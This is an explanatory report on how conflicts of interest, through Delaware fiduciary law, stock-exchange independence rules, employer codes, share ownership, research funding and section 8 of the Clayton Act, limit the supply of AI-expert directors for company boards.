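# How conflicts of interest limit the supply of AI experts for company boards

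## What boards need AI experts for, and what counts as a conflict of interest

A person has a conflict of interest when their duty to one party is at odds with an interest they hold or a duty they owe to another party. These conflicts limit who can serve on a company's board of directors. They especially limit the supply of directors with expertise in artificial intelligence (AI), because many of the people who know the technology best work for one of a few competing developers, own shares in them or depend on them for research money. A company that wants to appoint such a person may be unable to do so because of a law, a policy or the candidate's own caution.

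### What a board does and who joins it

A board of directors oversees a company for its shareholders, mostly by supervising the executives who run it day to day. Most large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law governs many boards. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law*, the board directs the company's business and affairs, every director must be a human being, not a firm, and the holders of a majority of the shares can usually remove a director with or without cause. In practice, the board sets long-term plans and hires and fires the top executives, according to the State of Delaware's official plain-language guide, *The Delaware Way*.

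Shareholders elect directors but seldom choose between rival candidates. Under New York Stock Exchange listing rules (NYSE, 2026), a nominating committee of independent directors identifies qualified people and selects or recommends the nominees. The shareholder vote mostly confirms the committee's choice. Henderson and Smith (2026), in *Seven Questions Boards Should Ask After the 2026 Proxy Season*, a memorandum from the accounting firm EY, put average support for directors at 96% and counted only a handful who fell short of a majority. A candidate with a conflict can drop out during the committee's search, before shareholders see the name. No public record shows these withdrawals, so it is hard to count the experts whom boards lose to conflicts.

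An AI-expert director is a board member with enough technical knowledge of machine learning to question management's claims about it. Delaware law expects directors to review critically what management tells them. In Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the annual document that asks shareholders for their votes, the lead independent director wrote that the board had overseen the development of frontier models, the most capable AI systems of their time. At an AI developer, management may tell the board that a training run is worth its cost, or that safety tests have ruled out a dangerous ability. An AI-expert director can ask how the tests ran and what they would have missed. A board without such a director can hire advisers, and Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on carefully chosen experts, but someone still has to know what to ask them. Henderson and Smith add that oversight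 takes more than technical credentials because the technology changes so fast.

Henderson and Smith found that 37% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, cited AI experience for at least one director in 2026, up from 11% in 2022. The share of all directors described this way rose from 1% to 5%. Companies write these descriptions themselves, and AI experience can mean having run a business that uses AI, so the share of directors who could find the flaws in a plan for training an AI model is probably smaller. Many companies have not started looking for AI experts. *Mind the Governance Gap*, by the shareholder advisory firm ISS, found that 245 of 3,048 US companies, or 8%, disclosed any board oversight of AI.

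The candidates for an expert seat are the people who have the expertise a board wants and are both willing and permitted to serve. There may be few of them because few people have the skill, because few qualified people want a job that takes time and carries legal risk, or because conflicts of interest bar people who are able and willing. Any of these could explain a low count of AI-expert directors, and the remedies differ. Training more researchers or paying directors more would not allow a board to appoint someone whom the law forbids to serve.

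Conflicts also reduce the supply of experts indirectly, by making them less willing to serve. A Delaware company may shield its directors from personal damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty, so an expert with ties to a rival faces a greater risk of liability that the company cannot waive.

### Serving two companies

The duty of loyalty legally requires directors to put the company's interests before their own and those of others. For example, they may not profit from the company's confidential information. Delaware's courts have held for decades that there is "no dilution" of this duty for a person who owes it to more than one company. According to Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, the court in a later case, *Trados*, found no safe harbor for divided loyalties either.

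In a hypothetical case, a machine learning researcher sits on the boards of two competing AI developers, A and B. In March, A's directors see the plan for its next model, which includes the start date, the computing budget, and test results suggesting that a cheap training method works as well as the standard one. In April, B's managers ask their board to approve a contract for computing power worth billions of dollars, on the assumption that only the standard method works. The researcher has good reason to think this assumption is wrong, but telling B's board why would reveal A's secret to a competitor, and keeping quiet would let B commit the money without information that one of its own directors has.

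Sharing confidential information and withholding it can both break the law. Dearlove and Barrett (2011), two Delaware lawyers, analyzed the same problem for directors appointed by a large shareholder. A director must keep confidential what she learns in the boardroom. She must also tell her fellow directors any material fact she knows about a transaction they are voting on, wherever she learned it. If both rules cover the same fact, she may be unable to meet her obligations to both sides.

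Dearlove and Barrett explain that the second rule is limited: a director need not disclose confidential information about matters that are not before the board. A researcher who sits on the boards of an AI developer and a hospital chain might therefore go years without the two roles conflicting. The limit helps a director of two AI developers much less, because both companies make decisions about the same things, such as computing power, hiring, training methods and release dates.

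A researcher who is only an employee of B still owes the full duty to A, and may not pass A's confidential information to B. The law firm Morris James describes a Delaware case about a director who was nominated and employed by the investor Carl Icahn's companies. The court held that the director could not share confidential information with those companies, which owned less than 2% of the stock and had no contractual right to a board seat. Good intentions may not protect a director either. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court Finds Dissident Director Breached Duty of Loyalty* (2012) covers a dispute at the company Shocking Technologies, where a director gave confidential information to an outside party and tried to discourage it from investing. The court found that the director had breached the duty of loyalty, despite the director's claim to have acted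 in good faith.

Delaware's judges have sometimes been more relaxed about directors sharing information when the company and the shareholder who appointed the director do not compete. In a 2000 case that Dearlove and Barrett discuss, the court let a director share a joint venture's information with the shareholder who had appointed him. That shareholder owned half the venture, the parties had a history of sharing information openly, and the court saw too little proof that the shareholder meant to compete. It also said that a company could restrict such sharing if the shareholder were a competitor. In a 2010 case involving eBay, the court accepted that protecting confidential information by keeping a competitor from placing a director on the board was a legitimate business purpose.

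Directors usually handle a conflict of interest through recusal, which means withdrawing from both the discussion and the vote on the matter. In *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), six of UOP's thirteen directors represented its majority owner, Signal. Two of them used UOP's own information to study whether Signal should buy the remaining shares, and concluded that any price up to $24 a share would be a good investment. The rest of UOP's board never saw the study. Signal's representatives abstained from the final vote, but they had taken some part in the deliberations, and the court held that abstaining did not cure the conflict. A director who plays no role at all in a decision faces much less legal risk, according to Dearlove and Barrett, though no blanket rule guarantees protection.

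In the invented case, recusing herself in April would keep the researcher out of trouble, but B would lose its expert on a question about training methods, the kind B presumably wanted an expert for. She would also still remember what she read in March. The law firm Weil describes a Delaware case in which a venture capitalist sat on a company's board while managing funds that had invested in it. The judge remarked that he had only one brain, and so could not avoid sharing information between the two roles.

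### Actual, potential and apparent conflicts

Conflict policies often distinguish actual, potential and apparent conflicts by how directly they bear on a decision. A computer science professor who sits on company A's board and owns shares in company B has an actual conflict when the board debates whether to outbid B for a start-up, because the professor gains if B wins. The conflict is potential when nothing on the agenda involves B, because the professor still owns the shares and such a decision could come up at any meeting. If the professor sold the shares before joining the board but still writes papers with B's chief scientist, the conflict is apparent, because a reasonable outsider might doubt the professor's judgment even if it is sound.

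Delaware's statute treats conflicts differently. For deals between a company and its own directors, or between it and an organization that they serve or partly own, the test is whether a director has a "material interest". That term covers an actual or potential benefit that one would reasonably expect to impair the director's objectivity in the decision. The appearance of a conflict is not enough. A deal can still go ahead despite a real conflict, and the conflicted director is generally safe from damages, if the board knows the facts and a majority of the directors without a stake approve in good faith. The statute has separate rules for deals with a controlling shareholder.

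This approach handles conflicts one decision at a time, so the person can stay on the board. Section 8 of the Clayton Act, a US antitrust law of 1914, can instead bar a person from serving two competing corporations, regardless of what either board decides. Apparent conflicts probably do most of their harm before any law applies, when a nominating committee with several candidates picks one who will raise fewer questions.

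### Why "independent" does not mean free of ties to rivals

Stock exchanges have their own test, which is whether a director is independent. An independent director has no job at the company and no other material tie to it or its managers, though the exact definition depends on the rule. The NYSE requires most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors, and the board must determine that each of them has no material relationship with the company. A director is automatically disqualified as independent if, within the last three years, they worked for the company or received more than $120,000 in direct pay from it in any twelve-month period, not counting director's fees and pensions.

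Nasdaq, the other main US exchange, uses the same three-year period and $120,000 threshold. Its general definition of an independent director is looser, excluding executives, employees and anyone with a relationship that, in the board's opinion, would interfere with independent judgment. A board could interpret this to cover a job at a rival, but Nasdaq's commentary refers to relationships with the listed company, and its automatic tests cover only those relationships.

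NYSE says "the concern is independence from management", so it does not treat even a large shareholding in the company as a bar to independence. A scientist who works for a competitor can also qualify, because they can be independent of management.

Business between the two companies might still keep a director from counting as independent. Under NYSE's rule, a director is not independent if, in any of the last three fiscal years, the director's current employer paid the listed company, or received from it, more than $1 million or 2% of the employer's revenue, whichever is greater. For a rival with $10 billion in revenue, that threshold is $200 million a year. Below it, the board has to judge for itself whether the relationship is material.

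Meta's 2026 proxy statement lists eleven of its twelve board nominees as independent. One of them is Marc Andreessen, a director since 2008 and co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. His firm has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Safe Superintelligence (SSI), according to *a16z*, a profile in the newsletter Not Boring. All three develop AI, and Meta is building its own frontier models. Calling Andreessen independent is consistent with the tests set by Nasdaq, where Meta is listed. Those tests concern his relationship with Meta, so shareholders cannot infer from the label whether his firm has stakes in Meta's competitors.

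The label of independence can also matter in court. Under the Delaware Code, if the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, courts presume that the director has no stake in a transaction to which he or she is not a party. A challenger needs "substantial and particularized facts" to overcome the presumption. Directors with ties to a rival can benefit from it too, because the exchange's criteria don't cover such ties.

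A director who fails the independence test can still serve on a board. A board of twelve can have five such directors and still meet the majority rule, although NYSE bars them from the audit, compensation and nominating committees. The exchange rules therefore rarely prevent an expert with ties to a competitor from joining a board.

Whether that expert can serve depends on three other questions:

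1. Is there a tie to a rival, such as a job, a shareholding or a research grant?
2. Does a law or policy make the tie disqualifying? The rule may be a statute such as section 8, or it may be the company's own, since Delaware lets a company write qualifications for directors into its charter or bylaws. The candidate's employer may have a policy as well.
3. Can the candidate remove the tie, or can the board manage it?

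A conflict over shares is usually easier to resolve than one over a job, because the candidate can often sell the shares. A scientist who leaves a rival developer to join a board gives up a salary for a part-time post and starts to lose the up-to-date knowledge that interested the board.

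## How jobs, shares and research money tie AI experts to rival companies

The number of AI experts disqualified by a job, shareholding or research grant depends on which company is looking for a director. A developer of frontier models competes with most other employers that train them, so many of the experts it might want have a conflict. A hospital chain that buys AI products does not compete with those employers, but the employers' own rules can still prevent staff from joining its board.

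### Where AI experts work

Most people who finish a doctorate in AI go to work for companies. In the US and Canada, 65% of the 2024 graduates who entered industry, academia or government chose industry, according to the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual review of the field from Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI. The share had peaked at 77% in 2022. It fell because the number going to academia grew from 79 to 145, even though the number going to industry also rose slightly, from 280 to 288.

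*The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, 2023) found that companies hired 21% of new AI PhD graduates in 2004 and almost 70% in 2020. It also found that companies' hiring of AI faculty from universities had grown eightfold since 2006.

New PhD graduates are only a rough guide to board candidates, since few companies would nominate one. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a study of publication records, found that many top researchers had also moved to industry over the past decade, particularly to the major technology firms. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to move. Their papers tended to be less novel and less influential afterward. One possible reason is that companies keep their best results secret. If so, a board that judges candidates by their publications would underrate people in industry.

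Experience with the largest models is even more concentrated. Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson found that industry produced 11% of the largest AI models in 2010 and 96% in 2021. A board that wants a director who has trained a frontier model must therefore look mainly among current and former employees of a few companies. If it needs someone who can check a supplier's claims about accuracy, it can choose from a much wider group that includes many academics.

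### What employers allow

AI companies restrict which outside boards their staff may join. Their published codes of conduct mostly require notice or approval rather than forbid outside seats altogether.

Google tells staff to avoid board seats at competitors or business partners if the seat could influence, or appear to influence, their judgment in a way that could harm Google. Staff should tell their manager before joining any outside company's board, and vice presidents and above should also tell the ethics office. Google says board seats "come with fiduciary obligations that can make them particularly tricky". These obligations include the duty of loyalty.

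Meta's code of conduct, *Innovating & Operating Responsibly* (2026), covers more kinds of organization, listing a seat on any outside board or advisory board, for-profit or nonprofit, among the activities that may require approval. Staff may not begin an activity that needs review until they have an answer. The rules can also apply to close family members' business relationships, which can create conflicts of their own, as in Holden Karnofsky's case at OpenAI. NVIDIA's *Our Code* lists board seats and advisory roles as possible conflicts and directs staff to a preapproval process. The test for outside work in Microsoft's *Achieving our mission* is whether it would harm the company's business interests or break an agreement the employee has signed.

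Google's code also covers business partners, which matters for companies that do not develop AI. Suppose a retailer rents its computing power from Google and wants a Google researcher on its board. The two companies may not compete in the relevant business, but the retailer's directors might have to decide whether to move the contract to Amazon. The researcher would then have a duty to vote in the retailer's interest, which could cost Google money, and under Google's code this conflict is a reason to decline the seat. Companies that want an AI expert on the board are often customers of an AI developer, so for many of them this restriction may matter more than the one on competitors.

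The codes contain no figures on how many requests managers refuse. Even such figures would leave out the employees who never ask because they expect a refusal, and the boards that never approach them.

People who leave a company no longer need its approval to join a board, but they must still keep its secrets. Meta forbids departing staff to take confidential information with them, such as product plans, processes, technical specifications and budgets. Meta and Google also tell their staff not to use confidential information from former employers. A former Meta researcher on another developer's board could therefore question a training method in general terms, but could not reveal that Meta had tried and abandoned it.

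This restriction weakens with time, because a two-year-old training plan is of little use to a competitor. But much of the expert's own knowledge goes out of date at a similar rate, which makes the expert less useful to the board.

A non-compete clause goes further than a confidentiality duty because it bars a former employee from working for a competitor for a set period, even if the person would reveal nothing. California, where Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, voids nearly all such clauses in employment contracts, though employers there can still stop current staff from working for a competitor on the side. English courts have traditionally enforced non-compete clauses when the terms are reasonable, so a researcher who leaves a London laboratory may have to wait before joining a competitor, while a colleague in San Francisco would not. Whether a clause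 covers a part-time board seat depends on its wording.

### Shares that are hard to sell

AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, or in options, which are rights to buy shares at a fixed price. Staff usually earn these in stages, often over four years, a process called vesting. Someone who leaves after two years typically keeps half and loses the rest. An expert who quits a rival to join a board therefore gives up unvested shares as well as a salary.

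The vested shares create a different problem, because the expert still owns them after leaving the job. If the shares trade on a stock exchange, the expert can sell them quickly. Shares in a private company have no such market, US securities law limits their resale, and the company's agreements often let it block a sale or buy the shares first. A former employee who has found a buyer may therefore still be unable to sell.

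Many private AI companies deal with this through tender offers, in which the company arranges for staff to sell some of their shares at a set price to outside investors or to the company itself. OpenAI held one worth $1.5 billion in 2024 and another worth $6.6 billion in October 2025, according to 智通财经's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), a report from a Chinese financial news service. The service reported in August 2026 that, in a third offer, OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of shares from current and former staff at a price valuing the company at $852 billion. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) put the amount cashed out by OpenAI and Anthropic staff at $14 billion.

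With sales this large, a lack of buyers no longer explains every shareholding. But the company still decides who can sell and how much. OpenAI opened its 2025 sale only to current and former employees who had worked there for at least two years, Fortune (2025) reported that August. It also limited each seller to $30 million. About 75 people reached the limit, according to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site 36氪. They probably included many early and senior staff, the people another company's board would be most interested in. A scientist who had $100 million in shares and sold the maximum would still have owned $70 million worth, and so would have kept a strong financial interest in OpenAI's success.

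Many people also keep shares that they could sell. Fortune (2025) reported in October that OpenAI had allowed staff to sell more than $10 billion in stock, and they sold at most about two-thirds of that. In 2026, investors were reportedly ready to buy $5 billion to $6 billion of shares from Anthropic's staff, but employees sold less, and 智通财经 suggests that some expected a better price after the company went public. Selling in a tender offer can free a would-be director from the conflict, but it may mean giving up a large future gain.

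For these reasons, former employees may still have conflicts of interest. OpenAI let former staff sell shares in its 2025 and 2026 offers, which shows that people keep stock after they leave. Those who hope to sell in the next offer may also want to stay on good terms with the company, since it decides who can take part. If they became directors of a competitor, both this and their shares would give them reason to be cautious.

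An initial public offering (IPO), in which a company first sells shares to the public, removes most of these obstacles. Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after an IPO that raised $81.34 billion, according to Xinhua's *U.S. AI startup Anthropic floats shares on Nasdaq with record IPO* (2026). SpaceX, which also develops AI, had set the previous record of $75 billion in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Companies that go public usually bar insiders from selling for some months. After that, a former employee who keeps the shares does so by choice, and a board can reasonably ask a candidate to sell them or place them in a trust.

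An employer's rules can also treat the same shares differently once the company that issued them goes public. Meta includes any investment in a private competitor among the situations that may require approval, but includes an investment in a public competitor only if it exceeds 2% of the shares. A Meta engineer who had kept a small stake from an earlier job at Anthropic would have been covered by the first rule until Anthropic's IPO and by neither rule afterwards, although the engineer's financial interest was the same. The engineer might still have a conflict, because Meta also warns staff in general terms against investing in a competitor.

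Some experts own part of a rival without having chosen it. A person who invests in a venture capital fund receives a share of everything the fund buys, often cannot sell that share for years, and has no say over the purchases. Under Google's code of conduct, a stake in a broad fund like this is generally harmless, but it may create a conflict if the employee controls the fund's investments. This distinction seems sensible, because a professor with savings in a fund that owns a little of 60 companies gains almost nothing from helping one of them, while a partner who runs the fund may have staked money and reputation on one AI developer and may also advise its managers.

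Acquisitions can create ties too. If an AI developer uses its own shares to buy a professor's start-up, the professor becomes a shareholder in the developer. The deal may also require the professor to work there for a few years or to wait before selling the shares.

Founders' stakes are easy to overlook when the founder is known mainly as an academic. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) found that a prominent article on AI policy did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to for-profit companies. One was a vice president of AI research at Meta, and the others included co-founders of companies such as Databricks, Together.ai and World Labs. A nominating committee that relied on the university affiliations listed in the article would have missed these interests, though a simple search would have found them.

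### Research money

Industry money reaches academics in several forms, and they differ in how closely they bind the recipient.

Personal pay, such as a consulting fee, gives an academic an obvious financial interest, but it is the easiest kind to end because the professor can finish the contract and take no more work. A grant to a laboratory may not pay the professor personally, yet be harder to give up because it can pay the salaries of doctoral students. A professor who joined the board of the funder's competitor might put the next grant at risk, and those students would lose their positions if the funding stopped.

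Computing credits let a researcher use a company's machines free or at a discount, which matters because universities are short of computing power. According to Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson, academic demand for graphics processing units, the chips that train most AI models, grew 25-fold on Canada's national research platform after 2013, and in recent years the platform could meet only 20% of it. A laboratory that runs its experiments on one company's machines cannot easily replace them, so it depends on that company even if it receives no money from it.

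A joint appointment, in which one person works for both a university and a company, creates the closest tie. Because the person is a company employee, the company's rules on outside board seats and its claims to confidentiality apply in full. The faculty of the Vector Institute, an AI research center in Toronto, has included a Google vice president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. The university work may also need the company's permission. Nvidia, for example, lists university teaching and research among the outside activities that may create a conflict.

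Joint appointments may be less common than these examples suggest. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), a study of research on language processing, cites earlier work in which authors with both a university and a company affiliation were uncommon across disciplines, at no more than 4.6%. That figure covers science in general, and the share in AI could well be higher. The figure also depends on authors declaring both affiliations.

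The other forms of support are much more widespread, at least at leading universities. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) listed the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for links to 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. Of the 149 professors whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point won a grant or award from one of the companies. When they also counted company money for graduate study and any past work for the companies, even an internship, 125 of 148 professors (84%) had a tie.

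The shares were higher for professors who worked on AI. Of those with known funding, 48 of 83 (58%) had received money directly, and 75 of 85 (88%) had a tie of any kind. The university breakdown for the 88% figure adds up to only 61, apparently because the Stanford and Berkeley rows repeat those for a smaller group, so that figure deserves some caution.

The missing data matter more, because Abdalla and Abdalla could not establish whether 52 of the 135 AI professors had received direct funding. The true share could be anywhere from 36% (if none of them had) to 74% (if all of them had). Professors with industry money might be more likely to publish a full CV, because awards look good on one, or less likely, because they don't want to advertise the connection.

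Even a precise figure would not show what share of professors have a conflict today, because the survey counted ties from any point in a career. A professor who spent a summer at Google in 2009 has no reason to favor it now. All four universities are among the richest and best connected in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying the results to academics in general. The survey may also miss some ties, because its list of companies dates from before Anthropic existed and it did not count computing credits separately. Its figures suggest that industry money is normal in the departments where a board would look first.

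*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) compared AI papers that acknowledged money from large technology companies with papers that had public funding or none. The company-funded papers attracted more citations but were more insular and favored recent work more strongly. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) notes that most scientists know they should disclose direct payments and stock, but they differ on whether to mention past funding, special access to data or collaboration. A committee that relies on the conflict statements in a candidate's papers could therefore miss a grant that ended last year.

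### Does funding bias judgment?

Academics who take industry money often reply that it does not affect what they think. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* supports part of this reply, because under its definition a researcher can have a conflict of interest without acting on it. Researchers also have good reasons to work with companies, which hold data and equipment that universities lack. When Abdalla and Abdalla showed early versions of their paper to colleagues, some argued that peer review was enough protection.

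Abdalla and Abdalla answer that medicine had peer review too, and that public health researchers did not consider it a sufficient defense against tobacco money. They argue that funding can change which questions researchers ask, and that long contact with a company can make its outlook seem natural. They think this can happen without anyone intending it, and they do not accuse individuals of dishonesty. They cite research from other fields in which industry funding biased results. They also found that 10 of 17 articles on AI's social effects in *Nature* and *Science* had an author with a financial link to a large technology company, though this does not show that the links altered what the articles argued.

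The evidence from AI research itself is mixed. The higher citation counts of company-funded papers could mean that companies pick good scientists and let them do good work. They could also mean that a closed circle of researchers cite one another, and the finding of insularity makes that explanation harder to dismiss. Citations measure attention, so they can't show whether the papers are honest.

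None of this tests how a professor with a grant from company A would vote on the board of company B. The grant seems unlikely to change most votes, because most of B's board decisions don't affect A. It could matter when B considers suing A, hiring away its staff or cutting prices to take its customers. But a nominating committee can pass over a candidate without proof of bias. Companies treat a competitor's money as a reason for distrust. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, Google dismissed a nonprofit's critical research because Oracle, which stood to gain from harm to Google, had funded the group.

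### An illustration with 1,000 experts

The same people often have more than one of the three ties, so adding up the numbers for each tie overstates their combined effect. The following example uses invented numbers for an AI developer that wants an expert director and will not accept anyone with a current tie to a competitor.

Suppose that 1,000 people have the expertise the board wants. Of these, 600 work for competitors, 620 own shares in competitors and 180 receive research money from them. These numbers add up to 1,400, more than the number of experts, because 520 of the 600 employees also own shares and are counted at least twice.

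To avoid double counting, the board can apply each filter only to the people left by the previous one. Removing the 600 employees leaves 400 people. Of these, 100 own shares in a competitor, and removing them leaves 300. Another filter covers the 120 of the 400 who receive research money, but 30 of them also own shares and were already removed, so it removes 90 people and leaves 210. If half of the 210 would accept the job, the board has 105 candidates.

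| Filter | People it applies to among all 1,000 | People it removes at this step | People left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works for a competitor | 600 | 600 | 400 |
| Owns shares in a competitor | 620 | 100 | 300 |
| Receives research money from a competitor | 180 | 90 | 210 |
| Would not accept a board seat | 500 | 105 | 105 |

Multiplying the overall percentages would also be wrong, because it gives too low a number. In the example, 60% of experts have a disqualifying job, 62% own shares and 18% have research money. If these ties were unrelated, about 125 people would have none of them. The actual number is 210, because the same people often have several ties, which leaves more of the others with none.

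The order of the filters affects which tie appears to be the main obstacle, but not how many experts remain. If the board checked shares first, that filter would remove 620 people, and the job filter would then remove only 80. A statement such as "jobs exclude 600 experts" is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if the job restriction disappeared.

Because these ties overlap, a remedy that removes only one kind can leave most experts ineligible. If every expert sold their shares at a fair price, 620 people would lose a tie, but 520 of them would still work for a competitor and 30 of the rest would still receive research money. Only 70 would become eligible, raising the number without ties from 210 to 280.

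A different company would get different results from the same 1,000 people. Few of their employers would count as competitors of the hospital chain, so the first filter might remove only the staff whose employers refused permission. Whether a tie disqualifies someone depends on which company is recruiting, so there is no single pool of candidates for the whole economy.

The available figures do not measure any real pool of candidates. Stanford HAI counts where new doctorates go, Abdalla and Abdalla counted past funding at four universities, and reports on tender offers give amounts of money without showing who still holds what. To measure a pool properly, a researcher would list the people with the expertise a particular board wanted, then find out each person's current employer, shareholdings and funding, and whether they would serve. Shareholdings would be the hardest to find out, because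 private companies do not generally publish what their former employees own.

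## How section 8 of the Clayton Act bars directors shared by competitors

Section 8 of the Clayton Act forbids one person to be a director or officer of two competing corporations above certain sizes. Lawyers call such a link an interlock, short for interlocking directorate. An employer can waive its own policy on outside board seats, but it cannot waive section 8. Neither good intentions nor recusal is a defense. However, the rule covers only a few kinds of position and depends on what the two companies sell, so many ties between AI experts and rival companies fall outside it.

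### Why Congress passed the rule

The Sherman Act of 1890 outlawed agreements in restraint of trade. *Anticompetitive Directors*, a 2025 law review article by Miles, Lemley and Van Loo, describes how companies got around it. Courts allowed restraints they considered reasonable, and companies looked for ways to coordinate without an explicit cartel. Some put directors on each other's boards, which gave competitors a channel for sharing information and a stake in each other's success. Two investigations that Congress had commissioned found such links among banks, manufacturers and railroads. President Woodrow Wilson asked for a ban, and Congress included one in the Clayton Act of 1914.

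In *Reading Intern., Inc. v. Oaktree Capital Management LLC*, the federal judge Lynch (2003) quotes the House and Senate committee reports on the bill, which said that one person on fifty boards could not serve those companies as well as "fifty capable men" who each sat on one. The committees were concerned with how much attention a director can give, and they assumed that companies could find the other forty-nine people. That assumption may have been fair for banks and railroads in 1914, but it is less safe for a board that wants one of the few people who have trained a frontier model.

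### The test

The current text of section 8, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, applies when five things are true:

1. The same person serves two companies at the same time.
2. That person is a director or officer of each. Any combination counts, so an officer of one company may not be a director of the other.
3. Both companies are corporations engaged in commerce, and neither is a bank or trust company.
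4. The two corporations are competitors.
5. Each has "capital, surplus, and undivided profits" above a threshold that changes every year.

The Federal Trade Commission's *Revised Jurisdictional Thresholds for Section 8 of the Clayton Act* (2026) set the size threshold at $54,402,000 from January 16, 2026. The FTC enforces section 8 with the Justice Department and adjusts the threshold in line with gross national product.

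The size test in section 8 counts a company's capital, surplus and undivided profits. Together these roughly make up its net worth, which is the term the notes in the U.S. Code use. Summaries of the rule often get this wrong. Miles and colleagues, for example, describe it as a test of assets. A company with $100 million in assets and $80 million in debts has a net worth of only $20 million, so section 8 does not apply to it. Revenue does not count either, so a start-up that has raised $300 million from investors and spent a third of it would probably meet the test without having sold anything.

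The hardest part is deciding which companies are competitors. Under the statute, two corporations are competitors if an agreement that eliminated competition between them would violate any of the antitrust laws. No court interpreted this wording until 39 years after Congress passed it, in *United States v. Sears, Roebuck & Co* (Weinfeld, 1953). The case concerned Sidney Weinberg, a director of both the retailer Sears and the tire maker B.F. Goodrich. Both companies' shops sold home appliances, hardware, tires, toys and other goods. Their shops competed in 97 communities, where they sold about $80 million of these goods in 1951.

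The companies argued that section 8 applied only if a merger between them would be illegal, which the government had not shown. Weinfeld disagreed because competitors can also eliminate competition by fixing prices or dividing up territory, and such agreements are illegal however small the sales involved. He also considered a merger test unworkable, because its result depends partly on the companies' purpose in merging, which nobody can determine when no merger is planned. He ruled that Weinberg could not serve on both boards.

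On this reading, two developers that sell coding assistants to the same customers are competitors, even if one has a tiny share of the market. A federal appeals court cast some doubt on this reading in 2012, when it remarked that section 8 should forbid an interlock only where a merger would be unlawful. The remark was not part of the court's ruling, and Miles and colleagues reply that it contradicts the statute's text and that Congress rejected such a standard in 1990.

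Hale and Philipoom, two contributors to CPI Antitrust Chronicle's *Interlocking* (2023), argue that the competitors a company names in its securities filings are not necessarily competitors under section 8. Suppliers and customers are not competitors for this purpose, so a chip designer can share a director with an AI developer that buys its chips. But if the chip designer also sells AI models, the two companies may be competitors as well, and the supply relationship will not exempt the shared director.

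### No proof of harm, and a mild remedy

An interlock that meets the test is per se illegal, which means the government does not have to prove that it harmed competition. In the Sears case, the government did not allege that the companies had fixed prices or that Weinberg had done anything wrong. Judge Weinfeld held that this made no difference, because Congress wanted to "nip in the bud" violations of the antitrust laws by removing the opportunity for them.

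A board that wants an AI expert therefore cannot win an exception with the usual arguments that the expert would leave the room whenever the rival came up, or that the board could find nobody else with the same knowledge. According to Miles and colleagues, one appeals court expressed doubt in 1984 that interlocks were per se illegal, but again only in a passing remark.

The case usually ends when the director resigns from one of the boards. If the director does not resign, the FTC can order the company to remove them. Miles and colleagues report that the government has not sought damages for an interlock and that the few private lawsuits have not produced any. They consider these remedies too weak to deter anyone, because a company that benefits from an illegal interlock keeps its gains and loses only a director.

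A director's resignation does not always end a section 8 case. The Supreme Court held in 1953 that a court may continue with the case, depending on whether the defendant remains free to return to "his old ways". An appeals court later held that the government can bring a case against the company as well as the director, reasoning that the company could otherwise replace one interlocking director with another.

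The mild remedy probably helps to explain why so many questions about section 8 remain open. Letting a director go is usually cheaper for a company than fighting for years over the meaning of "competitor". OpenJurist's *15 U.S.C. § 19*, a page on a free legal database, counts only 70 court decisions applying the section since 1914, the latest from 2020. This uncertainty can also keep experts off boards. The legal scholar Yaron Nili, whom Miles and colleagues quote, warns that companies unsure of the law may decide not to nominate a candidate.

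### Three exemptions for small overlaps

Congress rewrote section 8 in the Antitrust Amendments Act of 1990. The rule had covered only directors, and the new version added officers. Congress also narrowed the rule. The version that Weinfeld applied covered two competitors if either had a net worth above $1 million. The 1990 version applies only if each has more than $10 million, a threshold that has since been adjusted to $54.4 million.

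The 1990 act also created three exemptions based on competitive sales, which are a corporation's revenue from products that compete with those of the other corporation. The figures come from each corporation's last completed fiscal year. One person may serve both corporations if any of the following is true:

- The competitive sales of either corporation are below a dollar floor, which has been $5,440,200 since January 16, 2026.
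- The competitive sales of either corporation are below 2% of its own total sales.
- The competitive sales of each corporation are below 4% of its own total sales.

People also often misread the law's dollar floor, which counts only revenue from competing products. Miles and colleagues write at one point that the law applies only to companies with at least $5.1 million in revenue, the 2025 figure, without specifying competing revenue. A company that sells $500 million of accounting software and $3 million of AI tools is under the floor if only the tools compete with the other company's products.

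In the following cases, an AI expert wants to serve on the boards of both a large conglomerate and a smaller company. The numbers are invented, and both companies exceed the size threshold.

| Smaller company's competitive sales | Conglomerate's competitive sales | Can they share the expert? |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up: none | $9 billion of $300 billion (3%) | Yes: one company is below the dollar floor |
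| Start-up: $40 million of $40 million (100%) | $5 billion of $300 billion (1.7%) | Yes: one company is below 2% |
| Start-up: $40 million of $40 million (100%) | $9 billion of $300 billion (3%) | No |
| Software company: $60 million of $2 billion (3%) | $9 billion of $300 billion (3%) | Yes: both companies are below 4% |

In the third case, both companies have far more than $5.4 million in competitive sales, so the dollar exemption does not apply. The 2% exemption does not apply either, because competitive sales make up at least 2% of each company's total sales. The 4% exemption requires both companies to be below 4%, and only the conglomerate is, since the start-up is at 100%.

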